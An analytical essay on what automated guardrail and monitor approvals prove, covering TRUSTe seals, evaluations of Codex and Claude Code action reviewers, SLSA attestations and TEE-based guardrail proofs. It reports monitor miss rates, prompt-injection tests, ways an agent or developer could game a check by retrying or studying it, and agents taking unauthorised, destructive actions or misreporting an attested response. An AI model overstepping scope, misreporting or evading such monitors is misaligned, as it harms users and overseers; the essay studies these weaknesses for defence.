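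A company could instead audit passed emails, which at least samples its own traffic. Suppose staff read 1,000 randomly chosen passed emails and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of passed emails could still be bad. In the first email example, only 0.1% were bad before the check, so this audit couldn't show that the guardrail had done anything. To lower the limit to 0.01%, staff would have to read 30,000 passed emails without finding a bad one, but at the true rate among passed emails in that example, they should expect to find about three. This all assumes that staff would recognise a hidden instruction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise considers how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

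### When senders choose what to submit

So far we have assumed that bad items are sent without regard to whether they will pass. That fails if senders can find out, or guess, which items a check lets through and send only those.

The miss rate in the formula should be the share of bad items that pass, out of those that senders actually submit. If every bad sender submits only items that will pass, the miss rate is 100%, whatever the guardrail scored in testing. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / (1 − f), which is slightly above 1. In the first email example, all 100 bad emails would pass, along with 98,901 clean ones. About 0.101% of passed emails would be bad, compared with 0.1% of all emails, so a pass would very slightly raise the chance that an email is bad.

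A larger test set doesn't help with this. It would measure more precisely how often the guardrail misses unselected items, but the items now arriving have been selected. Liu tested detectors only on fixed public examples and calls the detection rates upper bounds, because someone who targeted a particular detector would lower them.

Selection can happen without bad intent. If a planning agent rewrites a blocked email until the check passes it, the final pass is partly a result of the number of attempts. A relying party that sees only the last verdict doesn't know whether it came on the first try or the fifteenth.

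The guardrail may still be worth having. If some senders can't find anything that passes and give up, the base rate falls and the company is safer. But the company would have to learn that from the base rate, since a pass would still be weak evidence that an individual email is safe.

### Seals on less trustworthy websites

The best-documented case of selection comes from website certification. TRUSTe was the best-known of several organisations that sold websites privacy seals to display. A seal differs from a runtime check, but visitors relied on it much as the planning agent relies on the "passed" mark, without seeing the basis for it.

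Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with safety ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's automated systems entered a fresh email address into each web form they found and counted the messages that followed. They also installed the programs that sites offered on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman took roughly half a million popular sites from a large US internet provider and counted how many of them SiteAdvisor's data marked as untrustworthy:

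| | TRUSTe-certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |

Of the certified sites, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. Of the untrustworthy sites, 0.38% held a certification seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

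Fifty sites is a small number, but chance is not a good explanation for the difference. A 95% Wilson interval for the certified group runs from about 4.1% to 7.1%, well above 2.5%. Edelman also considered whether certified sites had more features that could fail a test. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association was weaker but still statistically significant. It also held after controlling for popularity and type of web address.

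Edelman explains the result by adverse selection, the tendency of a loosely checked offer to attract the people it is least meant for. A site that visitors would otherwise distrust has a lot to gain from a seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments of their practices, and it earned fees from the sites it certified, so it had little short-term reason to turn applicants away.

The counts can't separate the quality of TRUSTe's review from the mix of sites that applied. The ratio of 2.2 is how many times as often untrustworthy sites applied as trustworthy ones, multiplied by how many times as often they passed once they had applied. Even a useful review that passed untrustworthy applicants half as often as trustworthy ones would produce a ratio of 2.2 if untrustworthy sites applied about 4.5 times as often. A visitor deciding whether to trust the seal needs only the overall ratio.

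Edelman predicted that the problem would grow as early, reputable members gave the seal a good reputation that later applicants could benefit from. Using archived member lists, he found that the untrustworthy share rose from 0% in 1998 to 3.41% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. (The 5.4% covers only the 924 certified sites on the internet provider's list.) The early zeros are weak evidence, since the second 1998 list had only 61 sites and, by the rule of three, the true share could have been as high as about 5%. The rise from 1.77% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 is more convincing, although Edelman had to assume that sites untrustworthy in 2006 had always been so.

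A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy. Edelman credits the stricter evaluation, which is plausible. But with only three cases, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.4% to 3%, so the seal may have been uninformative. The stricter process also had a backlog, and the privacy programme later closed to new applicants.

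TRUSTe rejected an earlier version of the study. TRUSTe (2006) wrote that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes first. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said it sometimes erred towards rating sites untrustworthy. A follow-up post, TRUSTe's *We Don’t Do SiteAdvisor* (2006), said the study compared unlike things and pointed out that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, a position he had disclosed himself.

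The objection to using SiteAdvisor as the yardstick has some force, because TRUSTe's seal concerned what a site disclosed about its use of personal data. Edelman acknowledges that a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify, but he replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good practice. If so, the study measures the gap between what the seal covered and what people inferred from it, which is what a relying party should care about. If SiteAdvisor was merely too strict, it should have been too strict about uncertified sites as well. The 12% rejection rate is weak evidence, because it doesn't show whether the rejected applicants were the untrustworthy ones.

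Edelman had also named four certified sites with objectionable practices. TRUSTe answered that two had left the programme, a third had been listed because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. Edelman responded in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the two departed sites had been certified for more than 13 months and the other for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad throughout.

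Edelman's data couldn't show whether TRUSTe had reviewed each site every year. In announcing its final order against TRUSTe, the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2015), restated its allegation that the company had skipped promised annual recertifications more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe paid $200,000 in the settlement, and that its chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out reviews in a majority of cases. A visitor looking at a seal in those years couldn't tell whether anyone had reviewed the site that year.

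## Automated approval of agent actions in two deployed systems

Some coding agents (AI agents that write and run software for a user) act as soon as a check passes, whereas a visitor who saw a privacy seal still had to decide what to do next. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user before taking a risky step. Both can now send that question to a second language model instead, and the action runs if that model passes it. Anthropic introduced this feature, auto mode, in March 2026, and OpenAI introduced Auto-review in April.

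### What reaches each reviewer

Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer checks only actions that need approval to go beyond those limits, such as editing a file outside the permitted folders. Actions the sandbox already allows run without review.

Claude Code sorts actions by type instead, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. It lets read-only tools run freely, and it also allows edits to files in the user's project folder because the user can inspect them later through version control. Almost everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier.

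| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Actions that the sandbox or the user's rules allow | Read-only tools, edits in the project folder, actions that the user's narrow rules allow |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their outputs | User messages and tool calls |
| After a pass | The action runs | The action runs |
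| After a block | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user | The same |
| After repeated blocks | Codex ends the turn after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | Claude Code turns to the user after 3 in a row, or 20 in a session |

Anthropic withholds the agent's own text from the classifier so that the agent can't argue for an action. It withholds tool outputs because hostile instructions arrive through them. The classifier also did worse on Anthropic's tests when it read both. But without them, the classifier runs into the observation limit. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

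Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts, such as whether an upload is going to a public or a private code repository. The same upload command can be routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public.

When Claude Code's main agent hands a task to a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever it asks for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the user's request is still available for comparison. It checks the subagent's actions again when the results come back, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning, and the main agent still receives the results.

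### Ten thousand actions in Codex

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use of Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer assessed the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The proportions depend on how a team sets up its sandbox.

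Of the original actions, 9,993 ran, and the reviewer never saw about 93% of those. A colleague who hears that a session "ran under Auto-review" therefore knows very little about any particular action in it. The sandbox was the only protection for most of the actions that ran, and it can keep an agent from changing files outside the project but can't check whether the user wanted a change inside it.

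The snapshot also doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions to measure that, so Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer partly on synthetic cases. It blocked 90.3% of the overeager actions, in which an agent takes a harmful step the user didn't ask for, such as an irreversible deletion, and missed the other 9.7%. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. If the users were right, the false alarm rate is 0.9%, and by the formula for odds, a pass cuts the odds that something is wrong to about a tenth of what they were.

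If the 9.7% miss rate held for the traffic in the snapshot and all seven denials were correct, the reviewer would have received about 7.75 bad actions and approved fewer than one of them. If the miss rate were 50%, seven correct denials would imply about seven bad approvals. The snapshot would show the same 713 approvals and seven denials in both cases.

These figures can also depend on what counts as a bad action. The reviewer blocked 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections (hidden instructions) in three attack categories, but 90.2% across all categories. Trębacz and colleagues say that the additional misses were mostly cases the reviewer judged not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

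They also write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". Their testers had found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect systems of this kind to offer deterministic guarantees. The 90.3% figure is for the April version, and OpenAI has changed the product since then. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an August 5 release that gave Auto-review safer defaults for models with strong hacking abilities.

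### Miss rates for auto mode

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17%, or about 9 of them, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%. On 10,000 real tool calls, which Anthropic treated as harmless, the false alarm rate was 0.4%. A pass therefore cut the odds that an action was overeager by a factor of about six, though the small sample is compatible with a factor of about three to ten.

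The 52 cases may also be easier than average. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the change's history. The request doesn't clearly cover overwriting anything.

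The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes or no without reasoning, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one flagged. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The second stage makes the product usable, since users would otherwise see about twenty times as many false alarms. Claude Code runs an action that passes either stage, but the two passes carry very different information about whether the action is dangerous. Of the dangerous actions, 6.6% pass the first stage, and about another 10.4% fail it but pass the second. Of the harmless actions, 91.5% pass the first stage, and another 8.1% fail it but pass the second. The odds that an action is dangerous after a first-stage pass are therefore about one-fourteenth of what they were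 before any check. After a second-stage pass, they are about 1.3 times what they were before any check. The 1.3 figure rests on only five or so dangerous actions and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but actions cleared at the second stage are still clearly more likely to be dangerous than those that passed the first.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. It is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

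Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two outside tests the company arranged before the change. In the first, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had succeeded, and Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

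The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the cases it had been given. But Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The rate on ordinary work could be higher or lower, because an attack built to fool a classifier is harder to catch than a clumsy mistake but may be easier to catch than an honest misreading of what the user wanted.

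In the second test, Trajectory Labs, another outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if the ten runs of each scenario always have the same result.

Even that limit applies to the whole product, and the classifier may have contributed very little to it. With the permission checks turned off, the attacks succeeded against the same generation of Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if three models each faced the full set. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, so the zero successful attacks in auto mode mainly show that the models resisted these attacks by themselves.

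The same evaluation is more informative about Auto-review. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time under Auto-review. The sandbox and the reviewer together stopped many attacks, but the figures don't separate their effects. Anthropic, which paid for this comparison with its competitor, notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review the week before the results came out.

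Auto mode's clean result also covers only those 72 scenarios. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's report that an attack on auto mode worked 80% of the time.

### What people catch when asked to approve

Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is a substantial improvement over running an agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Few users seem to review actions that carefully. By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though a careful user would also approve most of them because most concern harmless commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with.

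The company tested people directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed.)

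The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 of the same cases (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

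| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 11%. They caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that it blocked. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Blocking every command that either the tester or the classifier rejected would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

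The testers saw an ordinary permission prompt and didn't know the classifier's verdict, so their results don't show that human review after a pass is nearly worthless. The study didn't test whether people review a command less carefully when they know a check has already passed it, or more carefully when they review three commands a day instead of fifty.

The study has other limits. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a live database. Anthropic doesn't report how many different dangerous commands it used, so the interval above may be too narrow. The study also compared only miss rates, so a check that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still too large for these limits to reverse the result for clearly dangerous commands. The study is weaker evidence about commands whose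 danger depends on what the user meant, and the March misses were concentrated among those commands.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have chosen differently. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm across all use.

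Many users had stopped reviewing some commands more permanently, by writing standing allow-rules that let those commands run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that begins with "python".

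With a rule like this, the user issues a single pass in advance for commands that nobody has seen yet. The rule also changes what later passes cover. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest rules and restores them when the user switches to another mode, although Anthropic said in March that its list of rules to suspend would inevitably be incomplete. OpenAI advises Codex users to keep their rules narrow, because broad ones often remove the boundary that Auto-review is meant to protect. Two Auto-review users can therefore have very different shares of their agents' actions reviewed.

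### Vague requests

Nearly all of these figures come from the company that makes the product or from testers it hired. Academic researchers have measured much higher miss rates, on a harder kind of task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests of varying vagueness. One request was to cancel old jobs for a range of ticket numbers, when only some of the matching jobs were the user's to cancel. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

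Part of this is a coverage gap. Of the 253 actions in the test that changed something, 93 were file edits inside the project folder, which never reached the classifier, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. The classifier passed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did review (70.3%) and 68.1% of the safe ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.703 / 0.681, or about 1.03, so on this benchmark a pass was no evidence that an action was safe. Recent versions still exempt file edits. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that in version 2.1.288, permitted file operations inside the working folder skip the classifier.

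Ji and colleagues caution that their 81% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and they don't think the two figures contradict each other. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and in each one somebody had recognised that the agent was going too far. The benchmark deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, and it counted an action as unsafe if it touched anything outside an answer key. The 81% also includes actions that the classifier never saw. The rate is likely to be closer to Anthropic's figure for a user whose requests are usually specific, and worse for one who tells an agent to "clean up the old stuff" on a shared system.

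Newer versions do little better on the same tasks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reran the benchmark in November with both products. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, and Codex's missed 78 of 84. The researchers set Codex to require approval even for changes inside its sandbox, so its reviewer checked actions that would otherwise often run without review. Each checker also judged only its own agent's actions, so the two rates don't show which product is better.

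When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's checker under the original requests, it missed 10 on one occasion and 16 on another. Whether a borderline action passes therefore depends partly on chance. Replacing the checker's model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 cut the misses from 10 to 1, but only because Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

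Most of the misses had a simpler cause, which was that the checker had not been given the rule the action broke. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions (the total includes a third product, Qwen Code), that rule appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, the answer key might permit deleting only the user's own files when the request never mentioned ownership.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

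| | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False alarm rate, original request | False alarm rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |

Both error rates fell, which changing a threshold can't achieve. The agents also improved, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the scope stated. The sentences Yang and colleagues added came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would write worse ones, and nobody has measured how much of the gain would remain.

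Codex's remaining misses show that its reviewer's decisions depend on risk as well as authorisation, which it rates separately. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always with a comment that the action was reversible or limited in scale. A pass from Auto-review can therefore mean either that the reviewer judged the action to be authorised, or that it judged the action to be unauthorised but unlikely to do much damage.

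## What a signed pass proves

Unlike a bare pass, a signed record could state which of these two judgments the reviewer made. Software developers already exchange records like this. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for protecting software on its way from source code to users, defines one called a Verification Summary Attestation (VSA).

A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from a record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. Developers have long signed software files directly, but such a signature conveys only one bit of information, so the signer and the recipient have to agree beforehand on what it means, such as "we built this" or "we consider this fit for release". In an attestation, the signer states the meaning in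 the signed text, and the signature shows only who issued that text.

### The fields of a verification summary

A verifier issues a VSA after checking a file and any attestations that came with it against a policy. A company that trusts the verifier can then install the file without examining those attestations itself. This also lets the producer keep the details of its build process confidential.

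SLSA makes some fields mandatory in every VSA, and it also lists what a relying party must check. The two lists differ:

| Field | Must the VSA include it? | Must the relying party check it? | What can go wrong if it is missing or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject digest | Yes | Yes | A genuine pass for a clean file arrives with an altered file |
| Verifier | Yes | Yes | An unknown party passes its own package |
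| Resource address | Yes | Yes | The relying party accepts a package it didn't ask for |
| Policy | Yes | No | Nobody knows which rule the file met |
| Time of verification | No | No | An old pass looks like a new one |
| Result | Yes | Yes | A signed failure counts as a pass |
| Verified levels | Yes | Yes | A pass at a low level counts as a pass at a high one |
| Dependency levels | No | No | A check of one package looks like a check of everything it uses |

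The subject digest is a cryptographic hash of the file. The relying party hashes the file it received and compares the two values, and a mismatch means the pass belongs to a different file. The relying party also has to check that the verifier's name matches the signing key, because anyone can type a trusted name into a record. In SLSA's example, GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions, its own build service, but not for Google Cloud Deploy.

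The resource address is normally where the producer expects people to fetch the file. Checking it catches a mix-up that checking the digest misses. Suppose a registry delivers the wrong package together with that package's own VSA. The signature is valid, the verifier is the right one, and the digest matches the file. Only the address shows that the verifier passed a different package from the one the relying party requested.

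The policy field must identify the policy and should include a digest of the exact version. Without the digest, the policy's owner could change the text later, and nobody could establish which version the file had met. SLSA doesn't require relying parties to check this field, so a relying party can accept a VSA without knowing which policy was applied. In one of SLSA's examples, the relying party accepts a pass whose level is "unevaluated" and leaves the choice of rule entirely to the verifier. It learns only that the file passed, and SLSA compares this arrangement to traditional code signing.

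The time of verification was mandatory in version 1.0 of the specification and has been optional since version 1.1. Without it, a relying party can't tell from the record whether the verifier checked the file yesterday or three years ago.

A VSA's result is either PASSED or FAILED, and its verified levels show what the file passed. A sample VSA in Oracle's documentation shows why the relying party needs both. Macaron, Oracle's tool for checking where software came from, issued it in September 2024 for a version of a Java library. The result is PASSED, but the list of verified levels is empty. The VSA includes the text of the policy, which required the library to pass one check on its provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was built. A relying party that read only the result might assume the library had passed much more. One that followed SLSA's procedure and wanted Level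 2 or 3 would reject the library, because neither level is listed.

### "No dependencies" and "no claim about dependencies"

Most software packages depend on other packages, which depend on others in turn. The verified levels cover only the package itself. A verifier can also fill in the dependency levels, which give the number of these dependencies at each level. SLSA's sample VSA is for a package at Level 3 with five dependencies at Level 3, seven at Level 2 and one at Level 1. A relying party can see that one of the 13 dependencies is at Level 1, but not which one.

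An empty set of dependency levels means that the package has no dependencies, which is a strong assurance that there is nothing else to check. If the field is missing, the verifier makes no claim about dependencies, so the package could have none or 500 unexamined ones.

Programmers could easily erase this difference. In Python, for instance, they commonly read an optional field by substituting an empty value if the field is absent. A program that reads the dependency levels this way would treat every verifier that made no claim about dependencies as having vouched that there were none. Oracle's sample has no dependency field, so the program would misread it this way.

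If the field is present but omits a level, such as Level 1, SLSA requires readers to infer that no dependencies are at that level. The verifier makes no claim about dependencies when the whole field is missing.

The supplier email's "passed" mark can't record either distinction. A record modelled on a VSA could list zero attachments, list one scanned attachment, or make no claim about attachments. If the guardrail couldn't open the email's attachment, the record could make no claim about it, and the planning agent could then refuse to draft a payment.

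### What the build levels promise

The levels in a VSA summarise how hard it would be to tamper with a package or its provenance. SLSA's *Build* track defines three of them above Level 0, which has no requirements:

- **Level 1:** The package has provenance. It may be incomplete or unsigned, so it helps to catch mistakes but is trivial to forge.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance. The signature protects against tampering after the build.
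- **Level 3:** The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach. This protects against tampering during the build.

A verifier can't determine a build's level from the signature alone. According to SLSA's *Verifying artifacts*, it should look up the builder's identity in its list of trusted builders and the level assigned to each. "Level 3" in a VSA therefore combines a record of where the build ran with the verifier's opinion of the platform. That opinion may rest on an outside assessment, but in one of SLSA's examples it rests on the platform operator's own certification that the platform complies.

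Even SLSA Level 3 covers only whether the platform runs a well-intentioned build securely, and it doesn't stop a producer from running a risky one.

### Trusted execution environments

A build platform's signature is useful only to someone who trusts the platform. A user of an online AI service may not trust the company that runs it and can't inspect the company's computers. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature, can help by running a program in encrypted memory that neither the rest of the machine nor its operator can read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Early TEEs protected single processes and had little memory. Newer ones protect an entire virtual machine, which makes it more practical to run AI models in them.

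Remote attestation lets an outsider find out which program a TEE has loaded. The hardware computes a hash, called the measurement, of the program and the system software underneath it, then signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract. The outsider checks the signature with a public key from the TEE's vendor and compares the measurement with the expected value. In RFC 9334's terms, the TEE is the attester and the signed measurement is its evidence. SLSA distinguishes this machine-generated evidence about a running program from software attestations such as a VSA, which is a party's statement about a file.

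A matching measurement shows that the program is the expected one, but somebody still has to read the code to establish that it does its job. Relying parties also have to trust the vendor, and researchers have found ways to attack several TEE designs. Because the measurement also covers the system software, relying parties can at least reject versions with known flaws.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

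*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, by Xisen Jin and colleagues, applies remote attestation to a specific problem. A developer offers an AI agent as an online service and advertises that a well-known guardrail screens its responses. Users can't tell whether the guardrail runs, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's prompts. The proposed proof has four steps:

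1. **Measure.** The developer puts the guardrail inside a public program, the wrapper, which all of the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs must go through. The TEE loads the wrapper and computes its measurement, m. The private agent loads afterwards, so m doesn't cover it.
2. **Commit.** A user sends an input, x. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail, obtains a response, r, and computes d = Hash(x, r). Changing the input or the response would change d.
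3. **Sign.** The TEE signs a document that contains m and d, and the wrapper returns it with the response.
4. **Verify.** The user computes m from the wrapper's public code and d from the input they sent and the response they received. They compare both values with the document and check the signature with the TEE vendor's public key.

If everything matches, the user knows that this wrapper produced this response to this input inside a genuine TEE. To conclude that the guardrail checked the response, the user also has to read the wrapper's code.

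Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat with people online, and ran it on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, and a fact-checker called Loki that extracts claims from a response and searches the web for evidence. To test the proof, they changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times, and the response 100 times. Verification correctly failed every time. The cryptography makes that result almost certain if the programmers connected the parts correctly, so the tests are evidence that they did. The tests didn't cover cases where a guardrail makes a wrong decision.

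The delays were moderate:

| Step | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response, same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Response, same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating the signed document took another 0.1 seconds, and verifying it took about 5 milliseconds. In total, the extra time was about one second with Llama Guard and five with Loki. Individual runs varied by more than these differences, so the percentages are rough. Cost rose much more than time, mainly because the whole guardrail runtime has to fit in memory. The TEE needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much. Running a service all month would cost about $138 instead of $7.50, which a small business could afford.

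In these experiments, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the TEE, and the wrapper sent text to it through OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many AI models. The measurement therefore covers the wrapper's code but not the model. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine OpenRouter, but users still have to trust OpenRouter to run the model they expect. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the choice to the verifier.

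Their demonstration for the messaging app Telegram also proves less than the full design. It commits to the response but not to the input, so the signed document doesn't show which question the agent was answering. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The agent advises against it and adds a summary with the line "tee_verified: true". A language model wrote that line, so it isn't evidence. The evidence is in the signed document, which the wrapper attaches separately.

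The agent also tells the user in its summary that the document contains the exact response shown in the chat. But in the printed example, the response in the chat begins "No. You should not put the entire", and the one in the document begins "No. Do not put the whole". This may be an editing slip in the paper, or it may have happened because the agent composes its response for the attestation tool before it replies to the user. In either case, a user would have found the mismatch by comparing the hashes, but not by relying on the agent's summary.

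### Why running a guardrail doesn't prove safety

Jin and colleagues give several reasons not to treat their proof as proof of safety. The first is that guardrails make mistakes. A pass from Llama Guard 3 only halved the odds that an item was unsafe. Loki did somewhat better on its own test. It caught 81% of the non-factual items and passed 61% of the factual ones, so a pass cuts the odds that an item is non-factual to about a third of what they were (0.19 / 0.61). The precision figures imply that slightly more than half of the test items were non-factual, so about a quarter of the items that passed were non-factual too, and each of them could have carried a valid proof.

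The design also requires the guardrail's code to be public, since users have to compute the measurement themselves. A dishonest developer can study that code and adapt the agent to it. The agent also runs inside the TEE but isn't part of the measurement, so the measurement will still match if a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts, which can't execute code.

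The proof is expected to help honest developers stand out in a market where users trust nobody. It could, because it excludes developers who advertise a guardrail but don't run it. But the proof costs $138 a month, which dishonest developers can also afford, and it might attract them disproportionately, as Edelman argued TRUSTe's privacy seals did. Nobody has studied the proof in use.

Jin and colleagues also recommend that users insist on a guardrail that the research community considers best practice, since few users can judge a guardrail from its code. The user would then rely on the community's judgment as well as on the TEE, and the signature covers only the TEE.

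### Attesting to an audit

Schnabl and colleagues use the same TEE to attest to an earlier test of the model, rather than to a check on each of its responses. Their system works in three stages.

In the optional first stage, the provider loads a model into a TEE, which creates a smaller version by storing the model's numbers at lower precision. The TEE then signs a record that links the hashes of the two versions.

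In the second stage, the provider supplies the model and an auditor supplies the test code and questions. Both encrypt what they send, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the model, the code and the questions to a single score.

In the third stage, a user sends a prompt. The TEE confirms that it has loaded the audited model and returns the response with a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the response and the score.

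This addresses weaknesses in ordinary audits. The provider never sees the audit questions, so it can't train the model on them, and it can't substitute a different model after the audit, even by accident. A user who receives a harmful response can also prove to a regulator that the audited model produced it.

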